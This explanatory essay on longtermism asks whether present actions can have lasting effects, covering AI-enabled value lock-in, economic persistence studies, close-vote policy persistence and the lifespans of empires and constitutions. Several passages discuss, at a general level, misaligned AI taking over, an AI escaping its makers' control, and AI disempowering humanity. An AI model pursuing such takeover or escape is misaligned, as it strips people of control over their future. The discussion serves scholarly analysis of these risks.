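William MacAskill goes further in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), arguing that several events that are fairly likely within our lifetimes could shape the future for about as long as extinction would. He avoids relying on the word "lock-in" because it suggests that change is impossible, whereas rulers might be able to change course but never do so.

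Some of MacAskill's mechanisms give people more control over the future. The leading power could train an AI system to enforce a constitution and reload the original system whenever a dispute arose, as if Americans could ask James Madison what he had meant. Two countries could bind themselves to a treaty in the same way. Leaders might live indefinitely, and MacAskill imagines Stalin staffing his government, police and army with copies of himself. People could design their successors to share their values, so that a dictator's subjects sincerely supported the regime. A religious zealot could alter his own mind so that no evidence would shake his faith.

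Other mechanisms remove sources of disruption. New inventions would stop upsetting the balance of power once society had discovered everything important. A single world power would face no foreign enemies. And if star systems are much easier to defend than to attack, whoever claims them first might keep them indefinitely. Someone could claim them soon after an explosion in AI-driven technology, because launching small probes to every star system in the Milky Way, and to the galaxies beyond, would take only as much energy as the Sun puts out in minutes or hours.

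These mechanisms may not be equally powerful. Finnveden and colleagues cite an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg in which the average dictator would rule for only four more years if dictators did not age. Immortality would therefore do little to prolong dictatorships unless AI also protected them against coups and invasions.

MacAskill argues that people can turn a short period of control into a permanent one, which he calls "lock-in escape velocity". A government that is secure for 10 years can use that time to make itself secure for the next 20, then the next 40, and so on. Seventeen such periods cover 1.3 million years. If the government has a 10% chance of losing control in each period, it has a 17% chance of lasting through all seventeen. If the chance of losing control is 50%, its chance of lasting is about 1 in 131,000. So a government doesn't need near-perfect security from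 the start to last a million years, but its yearly risk of failure has to keep falling.

MacAskill estimates that events this century will remove about a third of the expected variance in how good the long-term future turns out to be. He attributes most of this third to causes other than extinction or AI takeover. The figure is a personal judgement, supported mainly by the many historical attempts to entrench power and by the new means of doing so that AI would provide.

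### Which outcomes would last

*The epistemic challenge to longtermism* emphasises that an action has lasting effects only if both the target state and its alternative are stable. Suppose that free societies collapse into dictatorship at a rate of once in 10,000 years, while dictatorships give way to free societies once in 10 million years. The difference between starting free and starting under a dictator then fades at the sum of the two rates, so it lasts about 10,000 years on average. The dictatorship's stability hardly prolongs the difference, because free societies would soon become dictatorships too.

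The main possible outcomes of the arrival of advanced AI differ in this respect.

| Outcome | What would preserve it | What could end it |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | Nobody is left to reverse it | Another species or aliens build a civilisation |
| Takeover by misaligned AI | Exact copying, no ageing, control of weapons | Goal drift, conflict between AI systems, aliens |
| Rule by a small group | Loyal AI soldiers, long lives, control over successors | A change of heart, foreign rivals, disloyal AI |
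| A good future | AI-enforced rights, resistance to coups | Competition, a coup, a later AI takeover, moral decline |

Extinction is the most secure of the four but may not leave the universe empty. MacAskill thinks it more than 50% likely that another species would build a civilisation on Earth if other mammals survived. If no species did, he sees roughly a 50% chance that aliens would eventually settle our part of space. That leaves about a 25% chance that it stays empty. If the replacement civilisations were as good as ours, preventing extinction would be about 75% less valuable than it seems. However, Tarsney considers it safe to assume that replacements emerge no more often than once in a million years, which is longer than most of his break-even durations.

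A misaligned AI that took over could use many of the same techniques as a human dictator. But the detailed engineering argument doesn't cover this case, because Finnveden and colleagues assume that someone has solved alignment and explicitly set aside what would follow an AI takeover. An AI system that escaped its makers' control might have trouble controlling its successors. Its goals could then drift, though we have no particular reason to expect them to drift towards ours.

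The argument applies best to rule by a small group, because it combines aligned AI with people who want to stay in power. A good future is harder to fix in place because its citizens would presumably want to keep learning and changing their minds. They would have to protect some things, such as basic rights and fair elections, while leaving others open. Finnveden and colleagues think they could do this with much the same tools. Tarsney's intuition is that reforms of institutions and values are generally easier to undo than extinction. AI-enforced institutions would be an exception if they work as described.

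Whether an AI civilisation that replaced us would count as a nullifying event depends on the purpose of the earlier action. Suppose that a project prevents a pandemic from killing everyone in 2030, and a misaligned AI takes over in 2045. The takeover would nullify the project if its purpose was a civilisation with good values, but not if its purpose was only that some intelligent civilisation should exist, as in Tarsney's model. Even in the first case, the project would still have changed the future, and the change could be harmful if the AI civilisation is worse than an empty planet. If the 2030 project had instead prevented an AI takeover, a takeover by another system in 2045 would cancel nearly all the benefit after that date, provided that the two AI civilisations were about equally valuable.

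The case for preventing AI takeover therefore rests on comparing a human-run civilisation with an AI-run one. MacAskill points out in the Forethought essay that people who think it hopeless to predict how good a populated future will be can't consistently claim that stopping AI takeover predictably improves the long term. They would need to explain why they can compare human rule with AI rule but not, say, American dominance with Chinese dominance. They could answer that human-run futures resemble one another much more than they resemble AI-run ones. MacAskill replies that human-run futures probably vary enormously in value too.

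### Competition and continued change

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that anyone will achieve the necessary dominance. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), he is sceptical of scenarios in which one AI system suddenly outgrows the rest of the world, and complains that MacAskill doesn't show how other scenarios would produce the same result. Frank Lantz's *Tales from the Drift Wars* paraphrases a conversation in which Hanson says more broadly that human values have changed a great deal throughout history and that we should expect this to continue.

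Past change is weaker evidence of future change if its causes are about to disappear. MacAskill compares history to a roulette wheel, which is unpredictable while it spins but always comes to rest. In *Weak point in "most important century"*, Holden Karnofsky writes that technology could remove ageing, the turnover of generations, natural disasters and much of the disorder that limits governments today. He thinks military competition is the cause most likely to remain. It might end if the first developer of advanced AI gained the equivalent of several centuries' lead within months, if the great powers agreed to divide up the galaxy, or if settlements in space proved easy to defend.

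If competition did continue, its results might still be predictable. Karnofsky describes a galaxy that fills up with the most ambitious, productive and aggressive digital beings, whatever anyone wanted at the start. That pattern would be stable, but it would make a good future harder to create. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has a similar worry that, even if people solve alignment, values such as preventing suffering may lose out to "locust-like" values that favour growth and power for their own sake. One participant in the discussion of his talk guessed that ignoring this problem entirely would reduce the future's expected value by about 20%. If competition does favour such values, people who want a good future would have to win the competition or stop it, and stopping it requires the kind of central power that could also become a tyranny.

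Karnofsky calls lock-in a weak point of his argument and his discussion of it thin. He thinks most of the case for paying attention to AI holds without it, because this could still be humanity's last chance to shape the move from a world run by humans to one run by something else. That is a good reason to care about AI, but it doesn't show that our influence would last. If billions of years of unpredictable change followed, the effects of what we did could fade like those of any other action.

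### Distance, aliens and convergence

A reader of MacAskill's *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better*, a short version of the Forethought essay, objected that the speed of light would prevent distant star systems from staying in regular contact, so they would develop in different directions. Finnveden and colleagues answer that each settlement could carry an exact copy of the original values and agreed rules for settling differences. If the aim was only to outlive the Earth, the institution could stay within a few light years of home. The reply works if AI systems can resist drift on their own, so distance adds little to the problem of drift.

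Aliens can't be dealt with in this way, because they might be stronger than we are when we meet them. Hanson expects a dominant power on Earth to face alien competition in roughly a billion years and concludes that "forever" isn't at issue. Finnveden and colleagues expect first contact to be billions of years away. Alien competition matters to anyone who cares about trillions of years, but it hardly affects whether persistence depends on a tiny chance. Even Tarsney's most pessimistic grant has to make a difference for only 83 million years if humanity stays on Earth.

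A more serious possibility is that different starting points lead to the same result. If there are moral truths that any careful thinker would eventually discover, a dictator, a democracy and perhaps an AI civilisation might end up with similar values. Preventing a bad start would then make only a temporary difference. Finnveden and colleagues admit that their claim that many different values could be locked in would be false for institutions willing to pursue philosophy wherever it led. It would still hold for institutions that refused, and a ruler who wants to keep power has a motive to refuse. MacAskill also doubts that values would converge. *No Easy Eutopia* and *Convergence and Compromise*, both described briefly in *Summary of William MacAskill's "Better Futures"*, argue that the best possible future is a narrow target and that humanity may well miss it.

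### The shift towards concentration of power

These arguments bear on which AI risks longtermists should work on. In May 2026, Michelle Hutchinson, a longtermist who had previously put extinction first, asked on the Effective Altruism Forum why so many others now prioritized the risk of extreme concentration of power. The people she consulted mentioned that AI systems understand human intentions better than many had expected, and that AI progress seemed slow enough for ambitious people to plan a seizure of power but too fast for governments to prepare. Others pointed to the state of American government, including less respect for the separation of powers.

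Hutchinson found these reasons solid but wasn't sure how far to change her priorities. She still had a strong intuition that the effects of most actions fade over time, and she suspected that social pressures explained part of the shift, since power concentration is a convenient cause to share with the many people who worry about it but don't hold longtermist values. But she also thought she might have been treating lock-in as certain for extinction and impossible for everything else. Preventing extinction this decade achieves little in the long run if humanity dies out a few decades later, and some political systems might last.

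MacAskill replied that AI safety is mainly about who will guide the future, since an AI that disempowered humanity would still spread to the stars. He estimated a chance of under 1% that some event before 2100 stops Earth-originating life from ever spreading to the stars, and a chance of over 50% of an event that meaningfully affects the long-term value of civilisation. He said that uncertainty about which effects are predictable lowers the second figure, but not enough to change the conclusion. He also estimated that AI safety receives 10 to 100 times as much money and labour as work on AI-enabled concentration of power.

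Another participant objected that human extinction is the most likely result of disempowerment. MacAskill disagreed and gave humanity a better than even chance, perhaps 80%, of surviving beyond 2100 in that case. He argued that an AI would need very little reason to spare us, because present civilisation uses about one part in 10 trillion of the solar system's resources. A third participant expected that either very few people would die or nearly everyone would. MacAskill also reported a survey at a meeting on existential security that ranked concentration of power first, misaligned AI second and biological risks fifth. Only 16 people answered, and he warned that they were probably unrepresentative.

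### What lock-in does to the odds

Preventing an AI takeover doesn't by itself put the world in a stable good state, because another takeover might follow. Suppose that in each later year there is a 1% chance that a bad outcome becomes permanent and a 3% chance that a good one does. The world then has a 75% chance of ending up in the good state, so preventing the first takeover has the same chance of making a permanent difference. If the two yearly chances are swapped, that chance falls to 25%. If a good outcome can never become permanent, the benefit eventually disappears, however stable the bad outcomes are.

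Lock-in can therefore raise the probability of persistence from tiny to ordinary, but the result then depends heavily on whether we reach a good stable state before a bad one. A donor might think there is a 50% chance that AI can stabilise a society for millions of years, a 50% chance that someone uses it to do so if it can, and a 50% chance that the society is a good one. That donor should expect an averted takeover to lead to a good and lasting future about one time in eight. A more sceptical donor who puts each chance at 10% should expect this one time in 1,000. Both probabilities are far above the billionths and trillionths associated with Pascal's mugging, although the chance that a particular grant averts the takeover may still be that small.

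The evidence for these three chances is uneven. Finnveden and colleagues argue in detail that stability is feasible. MacAskill argues that someone would pursue it, based on how often leaders have tried to entrench themselves. Neither argument gives much reason to expect a good result, because the tools that could protect a free constitution for a million years would protect a dictatorship equally well.

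## Studies that trace present differences to events centuries ago

The engineering arguments concern what AI might make possible, while economists have tried to measure how long the effects of past events have lasted without it. In a persistence study, they take an event that affected some places and not others, such as a slave trade or a wave of mob violence, and test whether the affected places still differ from the rest generations later. This work has little bearing on extinction, which is permanent. It is more relevant to values and institutions because each generation has to pass them on to the next.

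### How the studies work

Suppose that African countries from which traders took more slaves are poorer today. The slave trade may have made them poor, but traders may also have targeted places that were already poor, or bad soil may explain both the trade and the poverty. To tell these explanations apart, researchers begin with a regression, which estimates how an outcome varies with one factor while holding others constant. They then look for a natural experiment, an accident that influenced which places the event hit and that affects the modern outcome in no other way.

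Researchers also separate what people inherit from where they live by comparing children of immigrants who grow up in the same country but whose parents came from different places. The children share the same laws and economy, so differences that match their parents' origins probably come through the family.

Four well-known studies show the range of designs:

- **Slave trades.** Nathan Nunn (2008) compared 52 African countries by the number of slaves taken from them, relative to their land area. For a natural experiment, Nunn used the distance to the overseas markets where traders sold slaves.
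- **Forced mining labour.** Spain's colonial government made communities in part of Peru and Bolivia send men to the silver and mercury mines, under a system called the *mita*. Melissa Dell (2010) compared Peruvian households on either side of the old boundary, where the land should be much the same.
- **The plough.** Ploughing takes upper-body strength, which may have given men more power in the household. Alesina, Giuliano and Nunn (2013) tested whether fewer women have jobs today where people's ancestors used ploughs, and used the suitability of the soil for different crops as a natural experiment.
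- **Pogroms.** Voigtländer and Voth (2012) compared German towns that attacked their Jews during the Black Death with towns that did not, using several measures of antisemitism in the 1920s, 1930s and early 1940s.

Three of the effect sizes in the table come from replications in Jaime Sevilla's review *Persistence* (2023). They are in standard deviations, a measure of how widely a quantity varies. A country with slave exports one standard deviation above average had an income about half a standard deviation below average.

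| Past event | Later outcome | Time between them | Size of the link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slave trades, 1400–1900 | Income per person in 2000 | 100 to 600 years | 0.49 standard deviations lower |
| The *mita*, 1573–1812 | Household consumption around 2000 | About 190 years | About 25% lower |
| Plough use, mostly recorded 1800–1950 | Women's participation in the labour force in 2000 | 50 to 200 years | 0.32 standard deviations lower |
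| Pogroms, 1348–1350 | Antisemitic violence between the world wars | About 570 years | 0.11 standard deviations higher |

Sevilla reviewed seven papers, including all of these except Dell's, and many of the results weakened when he checked them more closely. When he controlled for how prosperous African countries were before colonisation, the natural experiment gave an effect of −0.36 with a standard error of 0.34, so the true effect could easily be zero. Among the daughters of immigrants to the United States, the link between ploughs and work almost vanished. Only one of the measures of German antisemitism remained statistically significant after he corrected for the number of measures tested.

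A related study by Nunn and Leonard Wantchekon, which held up better, found that Africans whose ancestors suffered more from the slave trades trust other people less today. About 43% of the people surveyed no longer lived in their ancestral homeland, and their ancestors' exposure to the slave trades mattered about three times as much as the exposure of the place where they lived. But Sevilla confirmed an earlier finding that the result disappears without respondents from Benin, Ghana and Nigeria, who make up a quarter of the sample.

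Sevilla concluded that the seven papers provide moderate evidence of long-term effects passed down through families. The link averaged roughly 0.28 standard deviations, or 0.11 in the natural experiments. On its own, a link of 0.28 accounts for about 8% of the variation in the modern outcome, and one of 0.11 for about 1%. Even if these effects are real, most of the present differences between places have other causes.

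### Effects that faded or reversed

Some large events have left few traces. Hans-Joachim Voth's survey, also called *Persistence* (2020), cites Davis and Weinstein's finding that the atomic bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki did not significantly change where people and industry are located in Japan. East Germans who grew up under communism favoured more government support than West Germans did, but younger people's attitudes have been converging since 1989, and the gap may close within one or two generations.

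Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson argued in 2002 that, among the areas Europeans colonised, those that were richest in 1500 are now especially poor, because the colonisers set up institutions there to extract wealth. If so, early prosperity had a lasting effect, but the opposite of the one most people would have expected.

Other effects seem to lie dormant. Ottoman armies pillaged many Austrian towns on their way to Vienna in 1529 and 1683. These towns were no more right-wing than others in the 20th century, but became more so after 2005, when the far-right Freedom Party began to campaign against Turkish membership of the European Union. A study that compared only the attacks with recent votes would find a link across more than 300 years, but would not show that politicians had revived it.

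Nobody knows how quickly such effects usually fade. Sevilla found no clear relationship between the size of an effect and the time it had lasted, but seven very different papers are too few to show whether one exists. He considers the rate of fading crucial for longtermists, because it could dominate estimates of the value of cultural change.

Voth reports that income per person in 1500 explains 20% of the differences in income between countries in 1998, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.45. If the correlation fell by the same percentage each year over those five centuries, an advantage would last roughly 620 years on average, and about a ten-millionth of it would remain after 10,000 years.

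A difference that faded this quickly would last long enough for a $1 million grant to break even in Tarsney's Earth-only model if the grant needs 170 years, but not if it needs 17,000. This comparison makes efforts to improve institutions or values look better than they should, because Tarsney assumes that civilisation is at stake in every year the difference lasts. The income data may also overstate how long the effects of past events last, since a good climate or harbour can keep a country rich regardless of its history.

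### How random maps can look like history

In *The Standard Errors of Persistence* (2019), the economist Morgan Kelly argued that many persistence studies greatly overstate the certainty of their results. Kelly pointed out that neighbouring places resemble each other, so a hundred towns may provide far less information than a hundred independent observations.

A hypothetical country has four regions of 25 towns each. In the Middle Ages, every town in the two northern regions had a pogrom and no southern town did. Centuries later, a separate coin toss for each region decides how all its towns vote. There is a one in eight chance that both northern regions vote one way and both southern regions the other. A researcher who treated the 100 towns as independent would put the chance of this at less than one in 10²⁹, and would wrongly conclude that the pogroms still affect how people vote.

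Conley and Kelly (2024) present a more realistic version in a paper with the same title as Kelly's. They scattered 250 imaginary towns over a square and generated two unrelated random maps, in which nearby towns had similar values. They called one map "Historical Variable" and the other "Modern Outcome", then regressed one on the other and got a t-statistic of −3.8. (A t-statistic is an estimated effect divided by its standard error, and researchers usually consider an effect statistically significant if its t-statistic is above about 2 or below about −2.) A standard calculation put the probability of a link at least this strong arising by chance at one in 10,000, but 10% of the simulations produced one. In 38% of them, the t-statistic was above 2 or below −2.

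Real maps also have broad trends, such as the divide between northern and southern Italy. Two variables that both change from north to south will appear related even if neither affects the other. In *Understanding Persistence*, Kelly applied three simple checks for such trends to 25 studies, and the effects typically shrank by more than half.

Conley and Kelly then re-tested one main result from each of 30 studies in leading journals. With simple controls for location, 10 of the 30 results were no longer significant at the usual 5% level. Their full method first removes broad geographical patterns and then divides the map into a few large blocks, usually four, that should be nearly independent. Only two results remained significant under this method. One linked local income to the intensity of the Spanish Inquisition, and the other linked trust to folktales in which tricksters are punished.

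The table gives the results for the four studies above and the reversal of colonial fortunes. Each figure is the estimated chance of finding a link at least as strong as the one observed if there were no real effect.

| Study | Original method | With simple controls for location | With the full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slave trades and income | 0.3% | 2.2% | 24% |
| The *mita* and consumption | 0.1% | 32% | 19% |
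| The plough and women's work | Under 0.1% | 4.5% | 18% |
| Pogroms and the Nazi vote | 1.2% | 1.2% | 7% |
| Reversal of colonial fortunes | 0.2% | 19% | 80% |

The criticism therefore applies to evidence of reversal as well as persistence. It also applies to one of the longest links in the literature, between technology in 1000 BC and income today. Simple controls raise the figure for that link from 0.2% to 83%. Voth had already found the link puzzling, because technology in 1000 BC poorly predicts technology in the year 0 or 1500.

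Conley and Kelly stress that they have not shown that these effects are absent. With only four blocks, a t-statistic must exceed 3.2 to be significant at the 5% level, so the test would miss many real effects. They think the legacies of history might be overwhelming or trivial, and that we can't determine which from the available data.

### Replies and newer methods

Voth, a co-author of the pogrom study, objected that Kelly's 2019 paper chose results that were likely to look weak. It tested only the first and simplest regression in each study, although later ones usually had more controls for location. For example, Becker and Woessmann found that Protestant counties in 19th-century Prussia had higher literacy. Random maps outperformed Protestantism 56% of the time in their simplest regression, but only 1% of the time once Voth included all their controls.

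Voth also complained that Kelly had tested only one of the five measures of German antisemitism, the Nazi vote in 1928. For attacks on synagogues in 1938, random maps outperformed the medieval pogroms only 2% of the time.

Conley and Kelly answered the first complaint in later work, which uses regressions with full sets of controls. The Prussian result still misses the 5% threshold, because a link this strong would appear 12% of the time if there were no real effect. But Conley and Kelly again used the Nazi vote to test the pogrom study, so Voth's complaint about the choice of measure still applies. The pogrom study also came closer to the threshold than the other three did.

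Voth considered a standard correction adequate for most of this literature. It allows for similarities between places within a chosen radius of each other, but that radius is hard to choose. Sevilla quotes Kelly's objection that Nunn and Wantchekon used a radius of three degrees on a continent that spans about 70. A wider radius may not help, because *Bandwidth Selection for Spatial HAC Standard Errors* (2026) finds that both too wide and too narrow a radius make researchers overconfident.

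Distance may also be the wrong measure of similarity, since two distant ports might have more in common with each other than either has with the farmland around it. In *Using Multiple Outcomes to Adjust Standard Errors for Spatial Correlation*, DellaVigna, Imbens, Kim and Ritzwoller (2025) propose that researchers use many outcomes to learn which places tend to be correlated. They found that many standard corrections are badly biased. Their own method assumes that the same places are correlated whichever outcome one examines, which they admit is highly stylised.

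These methods improve estimates of uncertainty, but if a continent contains only a handful of independent regions, they can't increase that number.

### Why the published cases are not typical

Even if every published effect were real, we could not use these studies to estimate how often events have lasting effects. Researchers choose events that seem to have left a trace, and journals are more likely to publish studies that find a link. Links can also appear by chance. If someone tested 20 historical events against 20 modern outcomes, about 20 of the 400 possible links would appear significant at the 5% level even if none were real.

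Voth gives the example of witch-hunts. The reasons for expecting medieval antisemitism to persist apply equally well to hostility towards women, so places that persecuted witches should have more traditional gender roles today. When he wrote, he knew of no paper that showed this, and he suspected researchers had looked and found nothing. He suggests researchers register their hypotheses before analysing the data, as development economists often do.

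Suppose one event in a hundred leaves a difference that lasts 500 years, and researchers study only those events. They would report persistence in every paper, even though an event chosen at random would have a 99% chance of leaving no such difference. The chance for a typical event is the relevant one for someone deciding whether to fund a reform today.

Researchers could learn more by comparing similar events with different results. Michaels and Rauch did this for the fall of the Roman Empire. Roman towns in Britain collapsed, and many of the towns that grew in the Middle Ages were in better places, with access to the coast or a river. French towns survived and mostly stayed where the Romans had put them, even when other sites would have been better. Towns thus kept their locations as long as they survived, but a collapse let people choose new ones. In *Historical Persistence*, Acharya,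 Blackwell and Sen say the main open question in the field is under what conditions effects persist.

Nunn's survey *Historical Development* identifies culture and formal institutions as the main ways past events continue to affect the present. AI might make both more durable if it can enforce rules for longer than people do or design successors that share its values. Estimates of how long effects can last based on the historical record would then be too low, but the record contains no cases that show by how much.

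### Lasting effects that nobody intended

A lasting effect is useful to a donor only if someone could have foreseen it. The slave traders and plough farmers in these studies did not intend the later effects on trust between neighbours in 2005 or on women's work in offices. MacAskill's essay for Forethought treats persistence as only one of the conditions an effect must meet to answer the objection that our influence fades over time.

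The direction of an effect matters as much as its duration. A lasting reform, like an AI project that might either lower or raise the risk, has little expected value if it is almost as likely to do harm as good. Persistence studies can't provide those odds or show how well people can predict such effects, because researchers learn the direction only after the event.

The Jesuits provide the closest case to an intended effect. They built missions and schools among the Guaraní people of South America until the colonial powers expelled them in the 18th century. Felipe Valencia Caicedo found that education and income are still higher near their missions about 250 years later, but not near Franciscan missions, which put less emphasis on schooling. The Jesuits wanted to educate their converts, so this effect is at least in the direction they intended. Yet in Conley and Kelly's re-test, the chance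 of finding such a strong link between the missions and modern literacy if there were no real effect rose from 2.4% to 51%.

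## How long states, laws and organisations have lasted

A donor who funds a campaign for an AI safety law needs to know how long the law will make a difference. That depends on how soon it would be repealed and how soon a similar law would have passed without the donor's help.

### Laws that barely passed

*Persistence in Policy: Evidence from Close Votes*, by the economist Zach Freitas-Groff, compares US state referendums that narrowly passed with ones that narrowly failed. All the results fell within 2.5 percentage points of the threshold for passing, which is usually 50%. Comparing all proposals, including those with lopsided results, would be misleading because popular proposals are more likely both to pass and to survive. A proposal that wins 50.3% of the vote is hardly more popular than one that wins 49.7%, and bad weather could have reversed either result, so the narrow winners and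 losers should be alike in everything except that the winners became law. The method would fail if campaigners could control results precisely enough to finish just above the threshold, but they can rarely do that in a statewide vote.

The sample covers more than 800 policies since 1900. A hundred years after the vote, just under 80% of the policies that narrowly passed were in force, compared with just under 40% of those that narrowly failed, many of which had passed later. Stanford IRISS's *Zach Freitas-Groff*, a profile of the research, reports a gap of 40 percentage points at 20, 40 and 100 years.

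So a law that is very likely to survive for a century can still make only half as much lasting difference as its survival suggests. Even so, a gap of 40 percentage points throughout a century means that a narrow win adds at least 40 years in force on average. Freitas-Groff notes that charities usually assume about five years when estimating the value of a policy campaign. He thinks the true average is probably at least 100 years, because the gap shrinks much more slowly after the first few decades, but this estimate goes beyond his data.

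He argues that the outcome of a vote tends to last because voters and politicians then move on to other matters. He found no evidence that policies gain support after they pass. Policies that attracted more public interest persisted somewhat less, and failed bills in Congress often passed later in a weaker form. The last two findings suggest a smaller gap for AI laws, because these laws are likely to stay in the news and they leave plenty of room for compromise.

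Muñoz Morán doubted that many actions reduce existential risk for more than 50 years, partly because politics changes. The referendums suggest that politics is less of an obstacle than Muñoz Morán thought, and in Muñoz Morán's models, 50 years of protection is worth nine or ten times as much as five years. Technological change may be a bigger obstacle, because a limit on the computing power used to train AI models could stay in force long after developers have learned to build dangerous models with less computing power.

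### Whether slavery would have ended anyway

In 1796, the British House of Commons voted 74 to 70 against a bill to abolish the slave trade. Parliament passed another in 1807, so the defeat delayed abolition by 11 years. But the same movement was behind both bills, and a close vote can't show what would have happened without that movement.

Eric Williams argued in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944) that reformers mattered less than economic change in turning Britain against slavery. Its sugar colonies, he wrote, were in decline, and its manufacturers wanted free trade instead of protection for planters. Seymour Drescher's *Econocide* (1977) used trade figures to argue that the colonies were still gaining in value when Parliament acted. Slavery was still valuable enough in the 1830s that Britain paid slave owners £20 million, about 40% of a year's government spending, when it freed most of the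 slaves in its empire.

In *Moral Capital* (2006), Christopher Leslie Brown notes that many people in Britain disliked slavery long before anyone organised against it. He traces the campaign to the American Revolution, when Britons and colonists accused each other of hypocrisy about liberty and opposing slavery became a way to gain moral prestige. He argues that the movement might never have formed without that crisis. MacAskill builds on this work in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) and concludes that abolition was not inevitable, and that slavery might still be widespread and legal if history had gone differently.

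Some evidence supports economic explanations of abolition. Russia freed its serfs in 1861, the United States abolished slavery in 1865 and Brazil did so in 1888, which suggests a common cause such as industrialisation. However, Britain pressed other countries to abolish slavery, so these cases are not independent of each other, just as neighbouring towns on Kelly's maps are not. Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union also later used forced labour on a huge scale, even though their economies were industrial.

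Williams's version looks weak, because slavery was profitable when Parliament acted. But slavery might still have ended by now without the original campaign, since the past two centuries offered many other chances to end it. If each later year had brought a 1% chance of another successful campaign, there would be an 87% chance that slavery had ended within 200 years. The original campaign would then have brought abolition forward by about a century on average, sparing millions of people from slavery but not making a permanent difference. Historians can't measure that yearly chance, because they have only one case to study.

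### Whether the risk of ending rises with age

A hazard rate is the chance that something that has lasted until now will end in the coming year. Tarsney's r is the hazard rate for the difference an action makes. The same formula, e^(−rt), gives a state's chance of lasting t years if its hazard rate is constant. Under that assumption, a 500-year-old state is as likely to fall next year as a new one.

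Researchers disagree about whether states follow this pattern. *The vulnerability of aging states* (Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues, 2023) examined hundreds of premodern states and found that their risk of ending rose steeply for about two centuries and then levelled off. The paper suggests that inequality, environmental damage or growing complexity may weaken states as they age. *On the Life Cycle of Empires* (Ciliberti, 2025) analysed 168 empires from the past five thousand years and found that their risk of ending did not change with age. The empires lasted 298 years on average, with a median of 210.

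Part of the disagreement may come from what counts as an ending. Scheffer and colleagues used a database that Kemp describes as a summary of expert opinion in *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset* (2024). In that database, a state can end through complete collapse, a change of dynasty or, in Rome's case, a change from republic to empire. In Ciliberti's data, the Roman and Byzantine empires count as one state, but each Chinese dynasty counts separately. The longest lifespans also depend on which states are included. Elam, in what is now Iran, and Venice are among Ciliberti's five longest-lived empires, but Kemp left both out because their dates or their status as states were too uncertain.

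The disagreement matters little over very long periods. Neither study finds that states become safer with age, and in both the risk is roughly constant after the first two centuries.

National constitutions last for much less time. The University of Illinois' *Well Constituted Constitutions* (2007) gives an average of only 16 years, and by 2014 only 14 of about 900 had reached 100 years, according to The Local's *Norway's constitution beats US rival* (2014). In I-CONnect's *Are Constitutions like Marriage?* (2009), the political scientist Zachary Elkins reports that a constitution's risk of ending in a given year peaks at about 27 in 1,000 at age 15 and falls to about 20 in 1,000 by age 50.

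These figures don't fit together well, since a yearly risk that never exceeds 2.7% implies an average life of at least 37 years. The average of 16 years may be too low because many constitutions are still in force and haven't reached their full age. *The mortality of companies* (Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues, 2015) shows how large this effect can be. It covers more than 25,000 companies listed on North American stock markets between 1950 and 2009. Among companies that both appeared and disappeared in that period, half were gone within about seven years. Including companies that were still alive at the end lowered the estimated risk of disappearing to 5.8% a year, which implies that half disappear within 12 years. This risk hardly depended on a company's age.

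Some monasteries have lasted far longer. Rost, Inauen and colleagues (2008) found in *The Corporate Governance of Benedictine Abbeys* that monasteries in southern Germany and German-speaking Switzerland lasted almost 500 years on average.

An organisation's work often continues after the organisation ends, and an organisation that survives may have changed. Mergers and acquisitions caused 45% of the company "deaths", while bankruptcy and liquidation together caused only 8%. The legal scholars Tom Ginsburg and James Melton attribute the long life of Norway's constitution, which dates from 1814, to how easy it is to amend. That is discouraging for anyone who wants to preserve particular values, because the constitution lasted through changes to its contents.

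### From centuries to a million years

Ciliberti's average of 298 years corresponds to a hazard of about 0.34% a year. If that hazard stays constant, an empire's chance of lasting 1,000 years is e^(−1,000/298), or about 3.5%. Five of the 168 empires in the data (3%) lasted that long, which agrees well with this estimate. At the same hazard, the chance of lasting a million years is e^(−1,000,000/298), or one in 10^1,457. The table applies the same calculation to the other institutions, using the hazard at age 50 for constitutions.

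| Institution | Yearly hazard | Chance of lasting 1,000 years | Chance of lasting 1 million years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed company | 5.8% | 1 in 10^25 | 1 in 10^25,189 |
| National constitution | 2% | 1 in 490 million | 1 in 10^8,686 |
| Empire | 0.34% | 3.5% | 1 in 10^1,457 |
| Benedictine monastery | 0.2% | 14% | 1 in 10^869 |

The figures in the last column aren't credible. The constant-hazard formula already fits poorly at 2,000 years. It predicts that 0.2 of the 168 empires would last that long, but Ciliberti's data contain two that lasted about 2,000 years, Elam and the Pandyan dynasty of southern India, although the dates are debatable. The lifespans of all the empires add up to only about 50,000 years. Even if none of them had fallen in that time, the hazard could still be as high as one in 17,000 a year, which would make survival for a million years practically impossible. Records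 of this length therefore can't establish whether an institution could last a million years.

The result also depends on the hazard, the chance of ending in a given year, staying constant. Suppose instead that an institution's hazard at age t is 1/(300 + t), so that it falls from one in 300 at founding to one in 600 at age 300 and one in 3,000 at age 2,700. The chance of reaching age t is then 300/(300 + t), which is 23% for 1,000 years and about one in 3,300 for a million years.

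The hazard has to fall quickly for the chance of lasting a very long time to be more than tiny. For constitutions aged 15 to 50, it falls by about 16% each time their age doubles. If that trend continued, a constitution's chance of lasting a million years would still be below one in 10^900. In the more hopeful example, the hazard eventually halves each time the age doubles.

As in Tarsney's models, uncertainty about a constant hazard can have the same effect as a falling hazard. The formula 300/(300 + t) also describes a group of institutions with constant hazards, if most of the hazards are fairly high and a few are close to zero.

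But past empires don't seem to vary this much. If they did, 23% of them would have lasted 1,000 years, and only 3% did. The data therefore give little evidence that some ordinary empires had a tiny chance of ending in any given year. A reasonable hope that an institution will last a million years has to rest on the possibility that future institutions will be unlike past ones.

### Whether AI breaks the historical pattern

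Those who expect a break from the historical pattern can point out that no institution in these records had the exact copies of values or the loyal AI systems that Finnveden and colleagues describe. If such institutions are possible, the lifespans of empires may be a very poor guide to how long they would last.

The sceptics' best evidence is that institutions end for many reasons, and AI would have to remove almost all of them to make institutions last much longer. Only a quarter of the monasteries that Rost and colleagues studied broke up because abbots or monks put their own interests ahead of the monastery's, which is the kind of failure that loyal AI would prevent. If all the monasteries eventually closed, and other causes had continued to close them at the same rate, perfect loyalty would have raised their average lifespan from 500 years to about 670.

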